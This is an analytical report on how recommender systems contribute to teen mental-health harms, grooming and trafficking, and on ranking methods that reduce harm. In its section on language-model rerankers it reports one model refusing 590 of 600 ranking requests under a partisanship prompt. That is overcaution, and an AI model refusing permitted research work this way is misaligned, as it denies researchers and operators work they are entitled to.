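In November 2025 an unsealed court brief disclosed an internal Meta experiment called Project Mercury. Motley Rice, a law firm representing US school districts, had filed the brief against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, the project began in 2019 and was meant to examine polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interactions. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. In this unpublished experiment, people reported feeling better and comparing themselves less with others after a week away.

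The brief alleges that Meta then ended the study, dismissed the result internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative", and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A staff member reportedly insisted that the findings were valid. Stone replied that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

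The brief argues one side's case, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose its quotations from documents that Meta had to hand over. The documents were not public when the brief appeared. Meta had asked the court to strike them, and said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Even if the quotations are accurate, they may omit a colleague's rebuttal or a weakness in the data. Those reported by The National include no sample size or effect size, so readers cannot judge from them how large the benefit was or how likely it was to be due to chance.

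The result is plausible, since it points the same way as the small improvement that Allcott and colleagues found. Project Mercury adds little to that evidence. It compared using Facebook with not using it, so it is not evidence about ranking, and the reported findings are not specific to teenagers. The allegation matters more for what it implies about Meta's conduct. If the company stopped research because it disliked the answer, its published studies are a biased sample of what it knows.

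### Molly Russell

In 2022, five years after Molly Russell's death, a coroner concluded that self-harm had caused her death, and that she had been affected at the time by depression and "the negative effects of online content" (quoted in Ahmed, *Can social media go from deadly by design to safe by design?*). The inquest heard that in her last six months she had encountered about 2,100 Instagram posts related to suicide, self-harm or depression, or between 11 and 12 a day.

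Amnesty International puts the 2,100 posts at roughly 13% of the 16,000 she viewed on Instagram in that period. The Center for Countering Digital Hate describes the 2,100 as posts she liked, shared or saved, in which case she probably saw more. Either way, the share is far below those in the most extreme audits and close to the 10.5% of body-focused posts in Meta's later study, though the categories differ. Most of a vulnerable child's feed can apparently look ordinary even when it contains a great deal of dark material, which a parent glancing at the screen could easily miss.

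At the inquest, a representative of Meta called the posts "nuanced and complicated" and said it was important to let people with suicidal thoughts express themselves. The coroner's conclusion carries weight because it rests on a real child's records, which no audit can supply. But an inquest examines one death and cannot show what would have happened with a different feed. The count of 2,100 also doesn't separate posts that Instagram recommended from posts she sought out or received from accounts she followed.

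### Telling cause from selection

Tracking teenagers' feeds and moods over time would leave the same doubt as tracking their hours of use, because an unmeasured event could affect both. An experiment could avoid this by reducing exposure for a randomly chosen half of the participants. A platform would recruit teenagers with their own and their parents' consent, and record their mood and any earlier distress. For the chosen half, it would stop treating watch time as a sign of interest in posts about dieting, bodies, depression or self-harm, and would limit how many of these posts appear close together. The other half would keep the existing feed and all its protections. Both groups could still search for whatever they wanted and would have the same access to support.

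If exposure fell and the vulnerable teenagers' mental health improved relative to the comparison group, the ranking would have been causing some of their distress. If exposure fell but their mental health did not change, their feeds would probably have been reflecting distress more than adding to it. If exposure hardly fell because they searched for the same posts, their own demand would better explain what they saw. Another group, given a feed ranked by stated preference, could test whether the problem is ranking by engagement or personalised ranking of any kind.

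About 19% of the teenagers in Meta's survey often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD among such teenagers, the experiment would need about 6,300 of them in each group, which means recruiting roughly 32,000 teenagers per group. Most universities could not run an experiment that large, but platforms routinely run larger A/B tests.

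## How recommendations help traffickers and other criminals

A platform can contribute to a crime in three ways. It can host criminal material, such as a false job offer, carry messages between an offender and a victim, or introduce people who did not know of each other, by suggesting an account or putting a stranger's post in someone's feed. The recommender system causes only the harms that come from these introductions. Web hosts and telephone networks host material and carry messages without ranking anything, so a better ranking system would not prevent the harms that come from those activities.

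Accounts of particular crimes often leave the role of recommendations unclear. Norring (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that Snapchat connected her 19-year-old son Devin with a dealer whose counterfeit pill killed him. The app may have suggested the dealer's account, or Devin may have searched for it or heard of it from a friend. Different recommendations would have helped only in the first case. Removing the dealer from the app might have helped in all three, and Norring says he kept selling to children there long afterwards.

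### Why the system matches offenders with victims

If an adult follows many 14-year-old strangers, an account recommender predicts that the adult will follow more and suggests other 14-year-olds. It has no record of why the adult follows them, and a gymnastics coach, an older cousin and an offender may produce similar data. Once one child accepts an offender's request, the system becomes more likely to suggest that child's friends, because they now have a contact in common with the offender.

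The same process links offenders to one another. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a particular interest. Someone with that interest who came across 100 random users a day would need about 100 days to find another person who shared it, but a system that ranks accounts by similarity could list several on the first day. This greatly helps people with a rare disease or an obscure hobby, and it works equally well for people who trade illegal images. If both people respond to the introduction, it counts as a success in an engagement score.

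Meta's staff reached much the same conclusion in 2019. Internal documents attached to Norring's testimony describe a case in which Instagram suggested a minor to an adult whose behaviour resembled grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). The documents give the root cause: "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended."

Suggested posts can also introduce a child to a stranger. Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feed, in August 2020. A former employee testified that young women received unwanted contact after Reels showed their videos to strangers. Staff had suggested leaving minors' accounts out of Reels, but Instagram did not do so.

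### What Meta measured

The most informative evidence is a June 2019 Meta report, because it includes a comparison group. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) describes the report, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented in its antitrust case against Meta. Meta had labelled some accounts "groomers" because of their behaviour towards children. Minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram suggested to groomers, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram suggested about 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. According to a slide quoted in Racket News' *Matching Teens to "Groomers" Was Once Part of This Company's Business*, 22% of these recommendations led to a follow request.

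If minors had made up 7% of the suggestions groomers received, Instagram would have suggested about half a million minors to them instead of 2 million, assuming the number of minors is proportional to their share of suggestions. By this rough measure, personalisation accounts for about 1.5 million of the 2 million. Compared with a system that never suggests minors to adults, the recommender accounts for all 2 million.

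Some of the gap between 27% and 7% may have an innocent explanation. An 18-year-old with friends still at school will get many more suggestions of minors' accounts than a 50-year-old will. If the users labelled "groomers" included young adults who simply message a lot of teenagers, their inclusion would have raised the 27% figure. The reports of the trial don't include the label's accuracy or the ages of the labelled users.

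*Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (Lieff Cabraser, 2025), the brief that disclosed Project Mercury, dates the 2 million figure to 2023. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since the FTC presented the original document in court. The date matters because Meta says it changed its recommendations between the two dates.

People have also misread the 22%, which is a share of recommendations, as a share of children. The documents attached to Norring's testimony multiply it by 2 million and conclude that 440,000 children received follow requests from groomers. However, Instagram may have suggested the same child to several groomers. If it suggested each child to three, groomers would have sent 1.3 million requests, and anywhere from 440,000 to 1.3 million children could have received at least one. If a few children accounted for most of the suggestions,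 the number could be lower than 440,000. Readers would also need to know how many requests the children accepted, and how often ordinary adults send a request after a suggestion. If ordinary adults also do so 22% of the time, groomers were no more likely than they were to act on Instagram's suggestions.

A later audit examined the adults whom Instagram suggested to teenagers. According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, it found in 2022 that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potential violators of its rules on inappropriate interactions with children to teenage users in a single day. The figure does not show how many of these people had done anything wrong. The brief does not give the total number of recommendations that day, but if 50 million teenagers each saw 20 suggestions, and each potential violator appeared once, about one suggestion in 700 was of this kind. A rate that low could look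 acceptable in performance data while still producing more than a million risky introductions a day.

There is more direct evidence of the recommender's role in the case of Facebook's friend suggestions. According to an internal document quoted in the brief, these suggestions were "responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". This figure covers actual connections and attributes them to a particular feature, but it too needs a baseline. If friend suggestions also produce 80% of ordinary friendships, offenders rely on them no more than other people do. Some offenders would also have found the same children without the suggestions, by searching or by looking through another child's list of friends.

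*New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports similar evidence from Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico in its case against Meta. Levine described an internal document about some 8 million accounts known to have had inappropriate interactions with children. About 31% of these accounts' friends were minors, whom they had found through recommendations. The school districts' brief cites a 2019 estimate that 3.5 million Instagram profiles were having such interactions through private messages. These counts depend heavily on the definition, the platform and the date.

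Meta told Racket News that the 2019 figures were "six-year-old research" and showed only one part of its child safety work. It told Bloomberg Law that it began restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018. Since 2021, it said, it has had technology to identify such adults, for example because a teenager has blocked them, and to stop suggesting them and teenagers to each other. The later documents suggest that this worked poorly at first. The audit that found 1.4 million potential violators came a year after the 2021 change, and according to another document in the brief, Facebook was still recommending minors and potentially suspicious adults to each other through the end of 2023.

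### Networks of buyers and sellers

Outside researchers have better evidence about how offenders find one another's networks than about how they find victims. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, a 2023 Stanford Internet Observatory report, describes large networks of accounts on which people who were apparently minors advertised sexual images of themselves for sale (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). It identifies Instagram as the networks' primary platform. Adult abusers make most of the material traded online, and they also coerce some children into producing images. The children in these networks are victims, even if they appear to be selling the images themselves.

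CNBC's *Instagram's algorithms are promoting accounts that share child sex abuse content* (2023) quotes the researchers' three reasons for Instagram's importance: sellers used hashtags widely, their accounts survived for a relatively long time and, above all, the recommendation algorithm was effective. Only the last is clearly about ranking. Hashtags helped buyers who were already searching, and the accounts lasted because enforcement failed. In *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried out alongside the Stanford study, Horwitz and Blunt (2023) likewise concluded that Instagram's systems guided users to these accounts.

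The study shows that the networks existed and that recommendations linked their members, but not what share of buyers found them through recommendations. As MediaPost's *Latest Instagram Crisis* notes, people outside Meta can't measure the network's full size precisely, partly because of legal limits on handling such material. A June 2020 test by Meta, described in documents attached to Norring's testimony, supports the researchers' account of how members were linked. Staff created an account and followed others that sexualised minors. Instagram then recommended more such accounts and posts, including one at the top of its Explore page that Meta had to report to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases.

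Meta set up a task force after the Stanford study, and several companies took measures against the networks. A smaller follow-up by the same team, Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*, found that the networks' tactics had changed. These sellers and buyers are trying to defeat the platform's safeguards, unlike a teenager who lingers on sad videos, so a filter that removes particular terms from recommendations may work in a test and fail a few months later.

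### False job offers and recruitment statistics

The evidence that ranking contributes is weaker for labour trafficking. Walk Free (2023), an anti-slavery group, describes leaked Facebook documents from 2021 about traffickers who used deceptive job advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to recruit migrant workers from low-income countries, who ended up in domestic servitude or forced sex work in the Gulf. A 2019 investigation found employers in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia trading domestic workers through Instagram and other apps. According to After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, Apple threatened to remove Facebook's apps from its store because of this trade.

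Most of this evidence concerns what the platforms hosted rather than what they recommended. The exception is a report, cited by Walk Free, that Instagram's algorithm promoted hashtags used to advertise domestic workers. This promotion could help buyers find sellers, but Walk Free does not say how many people saw the hashtags because of it.

*Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* (2024) describes two ways traffickers recruit victims. Some pick a target and build a false friendship or romance, while others post a false job offer and wait for replies. Account recommendations could help the first group by suggesting targets. Ranking could help the second by showing the offer to people who linger on posts about work abroad, who are often those most in need of a job. The researchers studied the false job offers with an anti-trafficking organisation in one African country, using observation,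 interviews and case files. They describe the traffickers' tactics and the features of suspicious offers, but they did not measure how victims came to see the offers. A platform could test whether its ranking plays a part by comparing how many people see offers later confirmed as fraudulent under that ranking and under a reverse-chronological feed.

Platform companies are paid to show advertisements, and they choose who sees them. Walk Free examined statements that ten companies made under British and Australian modern slavery laws. None reported checking advertisements for signs of modern slavery, though the laws did not require them to report on their platforms.

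Social media also helps some victims escape. Walk Free describes a Kenyan woman who found a cleaning job in Saudi Arabia through Facebook and was exploited there. She later posted about her situation on Facebook and got help from an international organisation. A rule that suppressed every post about domestic work in the Gulf would have hidden her appeal along with the false job offers.

The most widely quoted statistic on trafficking and social media comes from US court cases. After Babel, a newsletter critical of social media, calculates from the Human Trafficking Institute's data that traffickers recruited 215 of 949 victims, or 23%, on Facebook or Instagram. The figures cover federal sex-trafficking cases from 2019 to 2023 and include only victims whose place of recruitment was known. The true share among all victims could be lower, because online recruitment leaves records. It may therefore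 be easier to identify than recruitment in person, and prosecutors may prefer cases with such evidence.

The figure shows where recruitment happened, and ranking is only one possible reason. A trafficker might have used Facebook to message someone from the same town, to answer her post, or to contact an account that Facebook had suggested. If a recommendation made the introduction in a share r of the cases, and the trafficker would have reached the same victim anyway in a share s of those, then:

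cases added by recommendations = 215 × r × (1 − s)

The answer is about 32 if r is 30% and s is 50%, but about 1 if r is 5% and s is 90%. No public source gives either share. The 80% from Facebook's document is unsuitable for r because it covers every kind of inappropriate contact between adults and minors, and trafficking is a small part of that.

After Babel estimates that traffickers recruit at least 100,000 American minors a year on Meta's platforms. It averages two local studies of how common sex trafficking is, one in Florida and one in Sacramento County, California, applies the result to the whole country, and rounds the total down to a million victims. It then assumes that half are minors and that a fifth of those were recruited on Meta's platforms. The two studies differ by a factor of six. Without the rounding, the same method would give about 290,000 minors using the Florida study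 alone and about 48,000 using the Sacramento study. After Babel acknowledges that federal cases may over-represent Facebook and Instagram, and cuts the share recruited on Meta's platforms to 1% to reach a supposedly safe minimum of 5,000. No data support the 1% either, and none of these totals estimates how many minors were recruited because of recommendations.

Weak enforcement can add to the harm recommendations do, because an account that stays open can still be recommended. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified that the company suspended accounts for the "trafficking of humans for sex" only at the seventeenth violation. She described these violations as prostitution and sexual solicitation, so some may have involved consenting adults. She considered the threshold very high by industry standards.

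### The decision on private accounts

Only followers the user has approved can see the posts on a private Instagram account. Instagram can still suggest the account to strangers, but the setting limits what they can do afterwards. Meta considered for years whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default before it fully did so. Lieff Cabraser's brief reconstructs the decision from internal documents that the plaintiffs selected.

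In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, wrote to Adam Mosseri, who became head of Instagram that year, about strangers finding a girl on the app and messaging her. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," he wrote. In autumn 2019 Meta's researchers interviewed young users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. The growth team, whose job was to increase use of the app, replied that the change would "likely smash engagement".

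Researchers returned to the idea of a private default in March 2020. By then the growth team had predicted that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Other staff estimated that it would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in private messages. At that rate, it would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each teenage user lost. In April Meta decided not to change the default settings. An internal note argued that strict limits would stop new users from forming good relationships with people they didn't already know, which is a real disadvantage for, say, a young musician looking for an audience. According to the brief, however, managers had asked the researchers for a justification after making the decision.

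That summer, staff found 38 times as much inappropriate contact between adults and minors in Instagram's messages as in Facebook Messenger. *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reports internal emails that put the number of victims at 500,000 a day. In August, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching the private default at once. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta cancelled the launch, which it had planned for 2 September, because of the effect on growth, and gave the product team time to find ways of reducing the loss.

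Meta introduced a weaker version in 2021. The company restricted messages from adults to teenagers who didn't follow them, and showed new users under 16 in the US a screen with the private option already selected. Existing users got only a notification encouraging them to switch. In a Meta survey that July, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. In February 2022 the company found that adults still accounted for half of message requests to teenagers, partly because the restriction did not cover senders whose age Instagram didn't know.

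According to the brief, the delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. That figure is 5.4 million multiplied by the days in a year, which assumes that the rate never changed and that every unwanted message came from an adult. One employee complained in 2021 that the new default hurt teenagers' engagement badly and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", meaning Meta's measures of harmful behaviour. The complaint could mean that the weaker version didn't work, that the metrics were poor, or that private accounts protect children less than the researchers expected. A randomised test that tracked unwanted contact as well as engagement could have distinguished these explanations.

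In January 2024, Meta began blocking messages to teenagers by default from anyone they weren't connected to (Fortune, 2024). In September it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default for new and existing users. According to ABC News' *Instagram makes teen accounts private as pressure mounts on the app*, 16- and 17-year-olds can turn the settings off, while younger users need a parent's permission. Meta reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions. This suggests that few parents object, but it doesn't show what the teenagers want, since they can't remove the restrictions alone.

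Meta says it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) cites making teenagers' accounts private by default as a decision it made even though it could hurt engagement, and says that teenagers moved into Teen Accounts have had less unwanted contact. This account fits the 2024 decision but does not explain why the change came five years after Meta's own researcher recommended it. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Britt (2026) published a letter asking the company to explain the delay.

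Executives, not a ranking model, made this decision. They weighed a predicted loss of users against a predicted reduction in harm, and for years they gave more weight to the loss of users. A company that removed every engagement term from its ranking score could still reject a safety feature for reducing daily use.

The new settings make account recommendations more important in one respect. If only connected adults can message a teenager, an offender must first get the teenager to accept a connection, and a suggestion from Instagram makes the offender look more familiar. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the safety features between March and July 2025. According to After Babel, they judged 64% ineffective or no longer available. Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and those adults could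 then message them.

### Withholding recommendations from suspects

Meta told Racket News that it bans people who break its firmest rules on child safety, but that others only show signs of being dangerous. A company has to decide what to do about these people without knowing which are offenders. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 adult accounts belong to offenders, and a classifier flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of everyone else. The table compares its results with those of a stricter version, and with those of the same classifier on a platform that has fewer offenders. All the numbers are invented.

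| | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Offenders as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 offenders, 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 offenders, 50% detection, 0.05% false alarms | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 100 offenders, 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

Only about one in twelve of the people the first classifier flags is an offender, despite its apparent accuracy, because innocent users far outnumber offenders. Banning everyone it flags would remove about 11 innocent people for each offender. Those innocent people would lose their photographs and contacts, and some might lose a business. Half of the people the stricter version flags are still innocent, and it misses 500 offenders.

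Withholding recommendations harms an innocent person much less than banning them would. The platform would stop suggesting a wrongly flagged user to teenagers and teenagers to that user, who would probably never notice. The system flags 11 innocent people for each offender, so the measure is worth taking if keeping one offender out of these suggestions does more good than 11 such mistakes do harm. That condition seems easy to meet. Human reviewers could then decide which of the 10,890 flagged accounts to ban.

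If Meta's classifier was no more precise than the first one in the table, about 116,000 of the 1.4 million potential violators it counted were real offenders. This would greatly weaken that figure, but it would not excuse the recommendations, because Meta could have left all of these accounts out with little harm to the innocent majority. By July 2025 Meta was extending this approach to accounts that adults run for or about children. Neowin's *Meta removes 635,000 Instagram and Facebook accounts posing threat to child safety* reports that Meta will avoid recommending these accounts to potentially suspicious adults, or those adults to these accounts.

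Such a rule can protect only the teenagers whom the platform recognises as such. Lieff Cabraser's brief cites an internal estimate that 30–40% of teenage users are registered as adults. If the system treats 35% of teenagers as adults and misses 10% of offenders, and the two errors are unrelated, it will block 0.65 × 0.9, or about 59%, of the suggestions that would link an offender with a teenager.

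A platform could avoid having to identify offenders by never suggesting minors to adults. In 2019 this would have removed 7% of the accounts that Instagram suggested to adults. Aunts, coaches and 18-year-olds with younger friends would have had to search for minors by name. The rule would also need reliable ages, since it would not stop adults who had registered as teenagers. Meta's staff knew that groomers regularly did this.

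## Changing what the ranking system optimises

A ban on suggesting minors to adults overrides the ranking system. A company can also change what the system optimises. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels at which it can do so in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of the workshop of platform staff that Milli and colleagues describe. The lowest level is the score that orders each feed. Above that, engineers use metrics from a test of one or two weeks to decide whether to launch a change, managers judge teams over six to twelve months, and executives set company-wide targets such as daily users or revenue.

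Changing the score may achieve little if the launch tests stay the same, because they will still favour whatever raises the old metrics.

### Weights, surveys and quality ratings

Adjusting the weights given to different kinds of engagement is the simplest option. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Staff at the workshop generally found that actions which take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are better signs that a user will keep coming back. But they had no agreed method for finding the best weights. Testing each combination takes a large, long experiment, and records of past behaviour don't separate the effects of an action from differences between the people who take it. New weights also don't solve the older problem that engagement can reflect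 anger, as when a user writes a long, furious comment.

Survey answers provide information that behaviour lacks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop asked users about single posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Companies rank by predicted answers, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. With that correlation, posts predicted to score two standard deviations above average actually score only 0.4 standard deviations above it, on average. The predictions are therefore weak evidence about any one post, though they can still improve a feed of hundreds. Because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, a small group of very active users cannot dominate survey results as they can dominate likes.

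A quality rating scores a post regardless of who is viewing it, for example as clickbait or as informative. Many of the staff reported that quality and predicted engagement pull in opposite directions, especially for posts about politics and health. Two company experiments tested what happens when a platform changes how much quality counts:

- YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group.
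- Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than other users.

These results come from internal documents and interviews that give little detail about method, and they concern activity rather than well-being. But they are good evidence that a short test can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

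### Guardrails and penalties

With a guardrail, a company goes on pursuing engagement but rules out any ranking that does too much measured harm:

maximise E(π) subject to H(π) ≤ h

Here π is the ranking rule, E is the engagement it produces, H is the harm the company measures, and h is the limit. The company can get the same result by subtracting a penalty for harm:

maximise E(π) − λH(π)

λ is the amount of engagement the company will give up to avoid one unit of harm. The table compares three rankings, using invented numbers.

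| Ranking | Engagement | Measured harm | Engagement minus penalty, when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 98 | 6 | 92 |
| C | 93 | 5 | 88 |

With a limit of 6, the company must reject A and chooses B, the more engaging of the other two. Any penalty between 0.5 and 5 leads to the same choice. If the limit were 8, the company could use A half the time and B the other half, for an average harm of 8 and an average engagement of 99. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a general version of this method, in which a standard optimisation finds the best mixture of rankings and the system draws one at random for each feed. The limit then holds on average but not for every feed.

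The two methods respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose a better model raises A's engagement to 110. With a penalty of 1, A's score is now 100, higher than B's, so the company chooses A and harm rises from 6 to 10. Under the limit, the company must still choose B.

A penalty is one more weighted prediction in the ranking formula, like X's large negative weight on reports. Keeping a metric within a limit takes more upkeep. *ACT* (2025), which describes a system in use at YouTube, explains that apparently unrelated changes, such as a new input to a model, can push a metric past its threshold. Engineers then have to retune the settings for each experiment, so YouTube automated the retuning.

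At present, the company chooses h or λ. A penalty resembles Pigou's charge on smoke, except that the company pays no money and can lower the penalty when growth slows. Companies also sometimes reverse the problem, reducing harm only as far as they can without losing too much engagement. Zuckerberg did this in 2020 when he declined to launch a safer ranking if it noticeably reduced meaningful interactions. A regulator could set the limit instead, but it would need to trust the measurement of harm. Moehring and colleagues recommend that governments outside the United States require platforms to measure the total harm their recommender systems do to at-risk groups, and to publish the results.

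### Harms that escape the limit

Guardrails and penalties both depend on H, so both fail when H leaves something out. Rare harms are hard to detect even in large tests. Suppose that one teenager in 10,000 goes to hospital after self-harm in a given month, and that a new ranking raises the rate by a fifth. A test with a million teenagers per group would be expected to show 100 cases in one group and 120 in the other, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 15. A reliable test would need more than four million teenagers per group, as well as their hospital records. If the company launched the new ranking to 50 million teenagers, the ranking would cause about 1,000 extra cases a month.

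Tests of ranking changes miss harms that appear after the test ends. In Facebook's experiment with quality terms, the effect on activity reversed direction between one month and two years. The company measures activity almost perfectly, but it would find it much harder to trace an eating disorder that develops over a year to a ranking change that passed a two-week test.

Harms that occur off the platform may never appear in its data. A trafficking victim without an account adds nothing to H, so the penalty λH leaves out that harm however large λ is. The same is true of the hours a school counsellor spends with distressed pupils. A company can limit something it does measure earlier in the chain of events that leads to harm, such as messages from adults to teenagers who don't know them. It can also adopt a flat rule that needs no estimate of harm, such as never suggesting minors' accounts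 to adults.

A company might try to avoid these problems by asking users directly about their well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes can alter how many people report experiences such as harassment, but they seldom affect well-being, satisfaction or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. A guardrail on average well-being would therefore block very few launches and would miss some that it should block.

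### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose Republicans rate one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 1, while both groups rate another post 3. The totals are equal, but a bridging system that ranks by the lower of the two ratings puts the second post well ahead. X uses a similar principle to choose which Community Notes, the corrections that users write for each other's posts, to display. In 2020 Facebook's researchers found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

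The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest public test of such ideas. Stray and colleagues chose three of its five rankers through a competition and added two themselves. A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that Facebook, X or Reddit sent to a participant's computer, and a server altered them before they appeared. The study covered 9,386 American adults from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the presidential election. About 2,700 kept the platforms' own rankings, with the same short loading delay so that speed would not affect the comparison.

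| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
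| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The study found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

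Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. An index of experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world, worsened by 0.038 SD. The Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) rankers accounted for most of the decline. The ranker that also moved down toxic content did not significantly worsen experiences, so it has the best overall record of the five. Well-being, measured with five standard questions about mood, energy and interest, did not detectably change.

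The polarisation result is the least secure of the main findings, because it was one of ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance and it only just passed the usual threshold for significance. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and the shift is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though response rates did not differ between the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. Three of the rankers did not start until October, and on Facebook they started two weeks after that. These limits probably make the estimates too small.

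The result on X matters most to the dispute over engagement. If X's ranking already maximised use, any change should have reduced the time people spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms are not always on the "Pareto frontier", the set of rankings where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. That is a reasonable reading, but X may not have been trying to maximise time on desktop computers. It may have prioritised phone use, replies or advertising revenue, and the rankers could have reduced any of these.

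### Language models as rerankers

All five rankers used language models to judge posts, which makes it practical to rank by qualities that clicks do not capture. The judgements are not always sound. The team dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length, and never systematically validated the model that scored posts for Diverse Approval.

Language models can also do the ranking. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three models reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each point in the viewing histories of 97 American adults. Under a plain prompt, the models only had to match the videos to what the person had been watching. Under a constrained prompt, they also had to offer a wider range of topics and viewpoints and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos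 lower. The table shows, for right-leaning histories, the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither.

| Model | Plain prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |

YouTube's own order scored 48%, so asking only for personalisation pushed such videos up the list on two of the three models. The constraint brought the score below YouTube's on all three.

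The constrained prompt also matched people's interests at least as well as YouTube did, though less well than the plain prompt. Matching YouTube is weak evidence that safer ranking keeps videos relevant, because YouTube ranks for something else, and so its order scored no better than chance at prioritising videos similar to what the person watched next. No real viewer saw the reordered lists, so the effect on watch time is unknown.

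Other parts of the experiment failed. The constrained lists were no more politically varied than YouTube's, although the researchers had included variety in the prompt. When they tried a prompt that emphasised partisanship, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, which would be a serious fault in a live feed. The classifier for conspiratorial and extreme videos was right about only 62% of those it flagged, and the two people who checked it by labelling videos agreed only moderately with each other. A company that used such labels for a guardrail would be limiting what one model classified as harmful, which could differ from what is harmful.

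### A campaign to send people to bed

A further difficulty is that a recommender system keeps learning after someone intervenes in it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a striking example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it added a constant b to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m.:

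score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear, and it stopped for each user once they had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, 18.5% of the eligible group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others.

The eligible group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. These averages understate the effect on people who saw a reminder, since most of the group never did. For those who saw one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. People who never opened the app in the small hours showed no change, as expected.

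The researchers think that the campaign taught the system about tastes it had missed:

1. The system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, so it rarely shows them.
2. Because the user rarely sees them, the system gets little evidence that its estimate is wrong. Changing the recommendations has a cost, and such weak evidence does not justify it. The researchers call this range of weak evidence an "inaction zone".
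3. The boost puts a celebrity's reminder into the feed.
4. The user watches it, and the response is strong enough to change the system's estimate.
5. After the boost ends, the system keeps recommending related videos, and the user stays longer.

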